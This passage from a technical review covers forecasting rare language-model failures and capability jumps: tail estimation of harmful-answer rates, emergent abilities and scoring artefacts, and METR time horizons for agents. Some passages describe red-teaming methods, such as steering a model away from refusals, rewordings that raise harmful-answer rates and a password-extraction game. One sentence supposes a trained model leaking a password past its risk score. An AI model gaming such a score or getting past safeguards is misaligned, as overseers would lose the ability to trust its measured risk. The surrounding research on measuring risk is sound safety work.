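Their comparison also helped every method by adjusting the raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the raw estimates and found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The pairing method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method reaches a rare event through a chain of more common ones, much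 as six successive steps, each with a 10% chance, have a one-in-a-million chance overall. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, their method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the pairing method was the better choice because it tended to overestimate.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to a fixed query. The method alters the model's internal state to make refusals less likely, samples from the altered model and reweights the answers. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights. It also depends on a fixed definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues broadened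 the definition of a toxic story after sampling, estimates from two methods of this type were about 60% too low.

Their own method samples only from the original model. It pauses many answers partway through, copies the promising ones, drops some of the others and adjusts the weights so that the estimate stays correct on average. Under the broader definition, most versions of the method gave estimates within about 2% of the true rate. In a test with a true probability of about one in 80,000, the best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

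### Too few points in the tail

Fitting a line to ten queries adds uncertainty that better estimates of p don't remove. Even if the tail is exactly exponential, the best possible estimate of b from ten points has a standard error of about a third of b. In the earlier example, changing b by that much moves the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to 0.5% or 4.4%. Using more points reduces this noise but brings in less extreme queries, for which the line may not hold.

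Ten points are also too few to check the Gumbel assumption. Extreme-value theory describes the three forms with one number, the tail index, which is zero for an exponential tail, positive for a power law and negative for a tail with a maximum. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Luca Zhou, 2026) calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two tail indices near zero takes about 1,570 points above the threshold in each sample.

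In an experiment on toxic text with 100 points per condition, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise the tail index from 0.69 to 0.97, a difference of 0.28. With about 1,500 points, the difference shrank to 0.009. Every small sample had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. The high tail indices were also an artefact, because the toxicity classifier's scores piled up just below their maximum of 1. After Zhou converted the scores to a scale without a maximum, the tails were close to exponential or slightly lighter. The score ψ also removes the limit at 1, but it can't restore differences that a grader has already compressed.

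### Queries missing from the test

Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment queries from the same source and left cases where the sources differ to later work. Small changes in wording can change p greatly. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful queries 25 times each, without trying to get around refusals. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's p was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous rewording.

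They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest p among the other 70%, with good results. This is a much easier test than forecasting for real users, because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, and a random split puts rewordings of the same questions in both groups.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the straight-line forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, where p was the chance that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, the forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for 2,050 others from the same source, even though the extrapolation was only eightfold.

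The forecast error has several causes. Chance variation in the top scores tends to push the forecast up, which may help to explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. Curvature in the tail can push it either way, making the forecast too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter. A rare kind of query that the test set lacks always pushes it down. If one prompt in 100 million gets past a model's safeguards, a test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of missing it, while a deployment of ten billion would include about 100 such prompts.

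No method that uses only common queries can correct for this unless p on those queries is related to p on the rare ones. A difference between test and deployment can also determine the worst case even when it is too small for ordinary statistics to detect. In a game where prompts try to extract a password, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest group and the deployment prompts from the others. The forecast's squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8, so the typical error roughly doubled.

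Their remedy is to repeatedly split a large set of scored queries into a small test group and a large deployment group, and train the model to reduce the error of the forecast from the first to the second. In the password game, this cut the squared error about 60-fold and also made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model cut the squared error 3.2-fold. Training against a risk score can make that score less trustworthy, since a model could learn to leak the password in a later part of its reply that the score doesn't cover. They found no such leaks in 8,064 longer replies from a trained model. However, the method needs examples of the dangerous queries during training, so it offers little protection against a kind of query that nobody thought to include.

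## Sudden gains in capability

So far the model has stayed the same while the number of attempts or queries changed. Developers also want to know what a larger model will be able to do before they train it. As language models grow, their average error in predicting text falls smoothly, roughly as a power law. But scores on particular tasks can stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rise quickly. If a dangerous ability appeared that way, tests of smaller models would give no warning. All-or-nothing scoring can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump, although some jumps remain under scoring that gives partial credit.

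### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

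Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion from a flat curve. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of architecture.

The size at which an ability appears also varies between families of models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

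### How smooth progress becomes a jump

A model's loss on a token is −ln of the probability it gave to that token. On six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden gains, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on correct answers was already falling in models whose scores were still near chance. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) developed this observation into a simple mathematical model.

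Let q be the chance that a model with N parameters gets one token right, and suppose that the loss falls as a power law:

−ln q = (c/N)^b, so q = e^(−(c/N)^b).

Now suppose that a correct answer has L tokens, that the model gets each one right independently with probability q, and that the test gives credit only when all of them are right. The single-attempt success rate is then

p = q^L = e^(−L(c/N)^b).

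The power law is only for illustration, since any smooth rise in q has a similar effect. For an answer of 20 tokens:

| Chance of getting one token right (q) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 20 are right (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | one in a million |
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising q from 50% to 80% removes six of the ten errors but adds only one percentage point to the score. Raising it from 90% to 99% removes fewer than two errors and adds 70 points.

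Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with q = 80% has a 31% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 such questions and so looking unable to do the task. Testing only a few model sizes also makes a gradual rise look sudden.

Taking logarithms gives −ln p = L(c/N)^b, which is a power law in the number of parameters. Suppose b = 0.5 and a model has p = 0.01%. Models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as many parameters would have p = 5%, 40% and 75%. The first model would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly in the larger models. Someone who knew b and could measure the 0.01% could have predicted all three of the larger models' scores.

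All-or-nothing scoring explains why a score stays near zero for so long, but a fast rise also requires the loss on that task to fall quickly. In the formula, making the answer ten times as long has the same effect as multiplying c by 10^(1/b). With model size on a logarithmic axis, this moves the whole curve to the right without making it steeper. Going from p = 10% to p = 90% takes 22 times as many parameters when b = 1 and about 480 times as many when b = 0.5, whatever the length of the answer.

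### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they required every digit to be right, the scores jumped for answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

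Two other predictions held. With enough extra test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under the strict metric, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answer grew from one digit to five, as q^L implies. But four model sizes show a curve's shape only roughly, especially with a 26-fold gap between the two largest.

For their second test, they surveyed published results from BIG-Bench, whose tasks use 39 preferred metrics. They computed a score that divides the total change across model sizes by the typical change between neighbouring sizes, so a high value means most of the gain came in a few steps. At most five of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics: exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the right option gets the highest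 probability. That share would also be high if most tasks used those two metrics, so it is only suggestive. The remaining 8% or so appeared under two other metrics, so that figure is not a count of jumps that remain under smoother scoring.

On some tasks, LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, but the jump disappeared when the same tasks were scored with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities the model gives to the options.

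Some apparent jumps may also be due to chance. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten families of models give some 88,000 combinations, though the paper puts the figure at about a million. Researchers could examine these combinations and report the most striking.

In the third test, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff jumped. Another set learned to classify handwritten characters, and its score jumped as the networks grew when success required classifying every image in a short sequence correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics caused the jumps seen in language models.

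Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that their results don't rule out emergent abilities. An article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI went further and suggested that their paper could perhaps end the concern about unpredictable abilities.

### Objections to the metric explanation

Tokens in an answer are not independent, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge. One reason is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose q is 99% on half of the questions and 81% on the rest, so that it averages 90%. The model then gets 42% of 20-token answers completely right, compared with 12% if every question had q = 90%. This is the mixture effect again, with tokens in place of attempts. Unequal questions reach high scores at different model sizes, so they make the average rise more gradually and can't explain a jump that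 is steeper than the formula predicts.

The explanation also assumes a smooth rise in q without accounting for it. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called all-or-nothing scoring at best an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't explain why the individual steps of a solution start to improve. They also pointed to sudden gains on classification tasks, where a correct answer doesn't require a long chain of tokens.

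A more practical objection is that the all-or-nothing metric may be the one that matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a nearly correct password is rejected. In such cases usefulness does jump, even if edit distance improves smoothly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric depends on what people want to measure. Computer scientist Tianshi Li objected in Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable despite their result.

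But a sharp jump can be predictable. If p follows a known curve, a developer can keep the strict metric and forecast the jump, provided p is measurable in models where it is still very small.

### Measuring very small success rates

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured very low success rates with a method called PassUntil. For each question, they sampled answers until r of them were correct, or until they reached a limit such as 100,000 attempts. If getting r correct answers took K attempts, they estimated the success rate p as r/K. This method can detect success rates of around one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

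To save computation, they set r to 1 or 2. Their estimate is the value of p that makes the observed count most probable, but it is too high on average. When the true p is 1%, the average estimate is 4.7% with r = 1 and 1.9% with r = 2. Because they used the same method for the small models and the large one, comparing a prediction with a measurement is still reasonable, but the rates are probably too high.

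Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and ordinary text. They fitted the power law for −ln p to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used the fit to predict the success rate of the largest model. One version fits a single curve to the average for the whole test. The other fits a curve to each question and then averages the predictions, using the loss on the correct answer to help with questions that small models almost never solve.

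| Test and training data | Measured | Predicted, one curve | Predicted, curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), code only | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The most accurate prediction was off by 0.05% of the measured value, but the least accurate per-question forecast was off by 19%. The result for Emoji Movie, a task in which a model guesses a film from a string of emoji, is still notable because researchers often cited the task as an example of an emergent ability. However, the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest one used for fitting, so these results are little evidence of how accurate a forecast across a factor of 100 would be.

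Hu and colleagues note that OpenAI reported extrapolating much further for GPT-4, predicting its performance on some tasks from models trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI didn't publish its method and said that it still couldn't predict some abilities.

Even with precise measurements, some tasks didn't follow the power law. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-Bench tasks, each with only 20 questions, that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, −ln p fell faster and faster as models grew, so a forecast from the small models would have underestimated the performance of larger ones. On the other three, the smallest models had too few successes to show the shape of the curve.

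A product of many steps can't produce this acceleration. If the success rate of each step follows its own power law, then −ln p for the whole answer is a sum of power laws:

−ln p = c₁ · N^(−b₁) + c₂ · N^(−b₂) + …

The terms with large exponents soon become negligible, leaving only the term for the step that improves most slowly. The local exponent should therefore fall as the model grows, but on these five tasks it rose. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several alternative ways to solve a task, and that the fastest-improving one eventually dominates. A formula with two alternatives fitted the curves better, but it has more adjustable numbers, and Hu and colleagues describe their validation of the idea as superficial.

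### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

PassUntil doesn't work when guessing earns a substantial score, as it does on multiple-choice tests. These tests have a different problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% on a four-option question. If the other three options have 20% each, the model picks the right answer and scores 1. If one of them has 60%, the model picks that one and scores 0, even though the probability of the right answer is the same.

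They followed this effect through each stage of calculating a score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The first stage takes the log-probability of the right answer among everything the model could write. The second rescales the probabilities so that the listed options add up to 100%, and the third marks the answer right if the correct option has the highest probability. After each stage, they measured how closely the result on each question tracked the computation used in training.

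On ARC Challenge, a science exam, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the start, but only about 40% did after the rescaling. Turning the rescaled probabilities into a Brier score made little further difference, while turning them into right or wrong answers weakened the correlation again. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

Using more questions doesn't solve the problem, because shifts in probability among the wrong options don't cancel out. A shift changes the score only if it moves a wrong option above or below the right answer. A good forecast would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as computation increases, which might make forecasting easier. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability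 of a wrong one could vary by several orders of magnitude.

These results limit what we can conclude from the earlier LaMDA test. Replacing a strict grade with the Brier score can remove a visible jump, but it doesn't recover the information lost when the calculation includes the wrong answer options. So a smooth curve for past models doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast for the next one.

### Thresholds that remain on smooth metrics

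Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found sudden gains that remained when they changed the metric. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then tested them on 12 data sets. Models with the same training loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained on a lot of text or larger and trained on less.

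On eight of the data sets, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K word problems. On these, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. At that loss, a model gives the right next token a probability of about 11%, as a geometric average.

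Du and colleagues therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This would explain why a smaller model with more or better training can acquire an ability before a larger one. Plotted against loss, scores also bend upward at a threshold and then climb gradually instead of jumping.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the right option and the Brier score, to check whether the metric had created the threshold. The threshold remained under both. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before the threshold, but this was not evidence of learning. A model that gives each of four options 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75. One that puts 70% on an option chosen at random and 10% on each of the others averages 1.02.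 A model can therefore improve from 1.02 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident in its guesses. The same effect could make a curve such as LaMDA's look smooth before the model knows any answers.

This is better evidence for a real threshold than a jump in accuracy, but it covers only the two exams. All-or-nothing scoring could still explain the flat start on the word problems. The figure of 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so it can't serve as a warning level for other models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, likewise finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all.

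### Differences between training runs

Most studies train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models of each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each size. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, those that generalised well to the longer numbers and those that failed almost completely.

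As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common result jumped from failure to success once successful runs became the majority. A single series of models can jump earlier or later than that by chance.

For example, suppose that the chance of a successful training run is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. If a researcher trains one model of each size, there is a 57% chance that the smaller models all fail and the larger ones all succeed, which would look like a single jump. There is a 41% chance that a larger model fails even though a smaller one succeeded. In either case, the researcher could not tell from these results that the underlying probability was rising steadily.

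Zhao and colleagues also scored the runs by the largest loss on any token in the answer, which changes continuously, instead of by exact matches. They still found two groups, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause the split. One change was abrupt across the whole set of runs. No model below a minimum size succeeded, and successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers or two attention heads (parallel units within a layer). That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a failed run doesn't show that a model of that size is too small to learn the task.

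Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomly reset part of the upper layers, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this with 80 random resets for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the smaller model's scores split into a group near 0% and a group at or above 25%, the level of random guessing, and the split was also clear in the loss. With more than 20% MMLU questions, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. The larger model reached that level consistently with 10% MMLU questions.

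The group near 0% had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so this experiment is mainly about learning how to answer rather than learning the exam subjects. Learning the format might also explain part of the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found. Resetting some layers of a trained model isn't the same as training from scratch, so it is uncertain how much large models vary between full training runs.

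### Forecasting benchmark scores

Forecasts of a new model's scores often start from its expected loss on a sample of text, because loss is easier to predict than the scores themselves. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, and found that scores improved linearly with a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

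Measuring the loss on different text can even reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama data set seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another data set, C4, when the researchers measured the loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured the loss on computer code.

Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and found that the trends for three differed between the studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models tested there covered too narrow a range of losses, but the trend was visible across the wider range in the other.

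The 39% therefore applies to one set of models and tests, and a wider range of models might raise it. The reanalysis also uses data from just two projects. Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods could make forecasts more reliable, but until then they recommend that developers check for a predictable trend on each task and in their own setup before relying on it.

Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends in the average over dozens of benchmarks than in individual ones. But a developer worried about one dangerous ability needs a forecast for that ability, and a smooth average can hide a sudden change in any single task.

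## Errors that add up over long tasks

An AI agent has to get past every step of a long task, and one bad mistake can ruin the whole run, whereas one success is enough when a model gets many attempts at a problem. The arithmetic is the same as for a 20-token answer in which every token must be right, except that here the model is fixed and the task length varies.

### A product of steps

Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails with chance ε regardless of what came before, and the agent can't repair a failure. The single-attempt success rate is then

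p = (1 − ε)^n,

which is an exponential in the number of steps. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks.

The agent's half-life is the number of steps at which its success rate falls to 50%. It is roughly 0.69/ε, where ε is the chance of an error at each step, so it is 69 steps when ε is 1% and 693 when ε is 0.1%. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% would look like a small gain on a single-step test, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

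Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so it helps to treat length as continuous. Let S(t) be the chance that the agent has not failed by point t in the task. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far:

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t).

If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is S(t) = e^(−λt), and the half-life is ln 2/λ. An hour-long task is then exactly as hard as six ten-minute tasks in a row, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

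### How METR measures the time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, measured length by how long a task takes a person. Their original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program could score. METR still uses much the same procedure:

1. Pay skilled professionals to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. Where there are no reliable times, use an estimate.
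2. Run the agent six times on each task, and check the runs for cheating.
3. Fit a logistic curve, ln[p/(1 − p)] = a − c · log₂ t, where t is the human time in minutes.
4. Read off the time horizon, where the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, the fit gave a = 4.13 and c = 0.70. The curve crosses 50% where log₂ t = 4.13/0.70 = 5.9, which makes t about an hour, and it crosses 80% at 15 minutes.

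A two-hour horizon refers to how long people take on a task, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The horizon doesn't cover everything a professional does in two hours. The people METR times know nothing about the project beforehand, so they probably take longer than someone who works on it every day.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

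In November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used longer tasks. Its main findings, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays from The Information, are that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

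The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In its January 2026 suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Curve fitting also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

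### A constant failure rate per human minute

The logistic curve summarises the data without explaining why longer tasks should be harder. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human time, which makes its time horizon its half-life. Ord drew exponential curves over Kwa and colleagues' results for six agents. The exponential curves fitted better than the logistic for some agents, worse for others, and about as well overall, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord judged the fits from the charts, without a formal comparison.

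If the hazard rate is constant, one horizon determines all the others. The length at which the agent succeeds with probability q is ln q/ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon. The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The last column shows how long each stricter horizon will take to reach 40 hours if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Length for a 40-hour agent | Delay |
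|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 13 hours | 6 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 6 hours | 10 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 35 minutes | 22 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 3.5 minutes | 34 months |

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a week's work would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of about half an hour. Nobody has checked this directly. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would take many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on any broken ones. If the scoring were faulty on more than 1% of tasks, even a perfect agent would score below 99%.

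If success rates fall exponentially with task length, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough, given the noise. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) relayed METR's figures for GPT-5, an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, for a ratio of 0.18. Both agents' success rates therefore fall more gradually with length than an exponential does. This check is limited, though, because both horizons come from one fitted logistic curve, so the ratio measures only how steep that curve is.

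A more flexible fit gives stronger evidence against a constant hazard rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty for the AI systems was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. With a constant hazard rate, difficulty should rise between 2 and 30 minutes too, and an agent that succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks should succeed on only 21% of 30-minute ones.

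People's success rates fall even more slowly as tasks get longer. In Kwa and colleagues' data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord compares this with a constant-hazard prediction of 6.25% at 12 hours, but gets that number by halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, which is a power law. A constant hazard rate gives an exponential curve, which halves every 1.5 hours and falls to 0.4% at 12 hours. The correction strengthens Ord's point that people do much better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate implies. People may be better at fixing their mistakes, or the curve may average over people of different ability.

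Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. Ord argues that this means the hazard rate halved over the same period, whatever the shape of the curve. This is true if the hazard rate is constant, but not in general. For example, if the hazard rate falls during a task in proportion to 1/√t, halving it throughout the task makes every horizon four times as long.

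### Experiments that vary length directly

METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in more than length. Researchers can isolate the effect of length by building tasks from identical steps and changing only the number of steps. In most such experiments, the success rate falls faster than it would under a constant hazard rate.

Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the facts they needed, so the models only had to carry out the plan. At each turn, the model looked up numbers in a list and added them to a running total. Accuracy on single steps fell as the task went on, even for models that started out almost perfect. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors. Models made more mistakes after seeing errors of their own. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

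This effect matters only when an agent can still recover from an error. If a single error ruins the task, nothing after it can change the result, so the success rate depends only on the hazard rate of agents that have not yet made a mistake.

Hou and colleagues (2025) had models repeat one simple operation many times, such as replacing letters in a string or adding digits. Beyond a characteristic length, success fell much faster than the exponential decline that independent steps would produce. This suggests that the models weren't carrying out each repetition separately.

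Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reports the most support for the exponential. The study tested nine models on four kinds of task with 2 to 32 steps: keeping account balances, tracking a variable, editing a string, and using a tool to reveal a hidden chain one link at a time. An exponential fit the results better than both a straight line and a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. But a straight line and a threshold both imply a hazard rate that rises with task length, so the study did not compare the exponential with any curve whose hazard rate falls.

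The results for the hidden chain look quite unlike those expected from a constant error rate per step. With a constant error rate, the success rate at sixteen steps would be the square of the success rate at eight, which is shown in the last column below.

| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
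| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |

All the success rates in this experiment are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 runs. Even so, chance can hardly explain the results for the Llama and Qwen models. But these models are much less capable than current ones, which may fail at quite different task lengths.

Mittal also infers a rising hazard rate from the average accuracy of steps, which fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But this average includes runs that had already gone wrong, and agents rarely recovered after an error. Average accuracy would therefore fall even if the hazard rate were constant, because more runs would contain an earlier error as they went on.

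The effect of averaging appears again in the study's forecasts for longer tasks. Mittal projects a success rate of 42% at eight steps and 24% at 100, supposedly from an average step reliability of 0.61. If every step had that reliability, the success rate would be only 2% at eight steps. An exponential curve that passed through 42% at eight steps would fall to 0.002% at 100. The projections make sense only if they average separate curves for different models and tasks, in which case the most reliable combinations account for nearly all the success at 100 steps.

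Mittal also tested whether success declined because of the amount of text the model had to read. Giving the agent a shortened history made success fall faster with the number of steps. Giving it all the instructions at once lowered success overall but hardly changed the rate of decline. The number of steps therefore seems to matter more than the length of the text, though a shortened history may leave out information the agent needs.

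In less artificial tasks, success rates fall faster than an exponential curve predicts for some models and slower for others. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of four lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. A constant failure rate predicts 33.0% on tasks about four times as long, but the model completed only 22.2%. The ten-model average fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the same calculation predicts 34%. Averaging models of unequal ability accounts for part of that gap. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 each succeeded at least 79% of the time on the longest tasks.

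### Whether errors must compound

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models have a basic flaw because they write one token at a time. If each token has a chance ε of taking the answer off every correct path, multiplying the chances of success at each step gives an answer of n tokens a probability of (1 − ε)^n of being right. LeCun concluded that long answers are bound to go wrong and that fixing this would take a different kind of model.

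With ε = 0.1%, the formula gives a 10,000-token answer a 0.005% chance of being right, yet reasoning models now often reach correct answers after writing that much. An even chance of success at that length would require ε to be about 0.007%. Models probably produce wrong tokens more often than that, but they can recover from them. A model can write a false step, detect the contradiction a few lines later and go back.

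The formula remains valid if ε counts only the errors that the agent never repairs. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of them, its rate of fatal errors is 0.1% per step, and its half-life rises from 69 steps to 693. Success still falls exponentially, so LeCun is right that any agent with a constant rate of fatal errors will fail if the task is long enough. But the argument doesn't specify how long that is, or show that developers can't reduce the rate. A 40-hour half-life corresponds to a fatal error rate of about 1.7% per hour of human work.

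Reliable checks can remove the exponential decline in success as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each of 1,000 steps, it will complete the task without error about once in 23,000 runs. If it tests its work after every 50 steps and redoes the block when the test fails, each attempt at a block succeeds 61% of the time. The agent then needs about 33 attempts to get through all 20 blocks, or about 1,650 steps, so errors add work instead of ruining the task. If the test misses some errors, those still accumulate, but at a lower rate.

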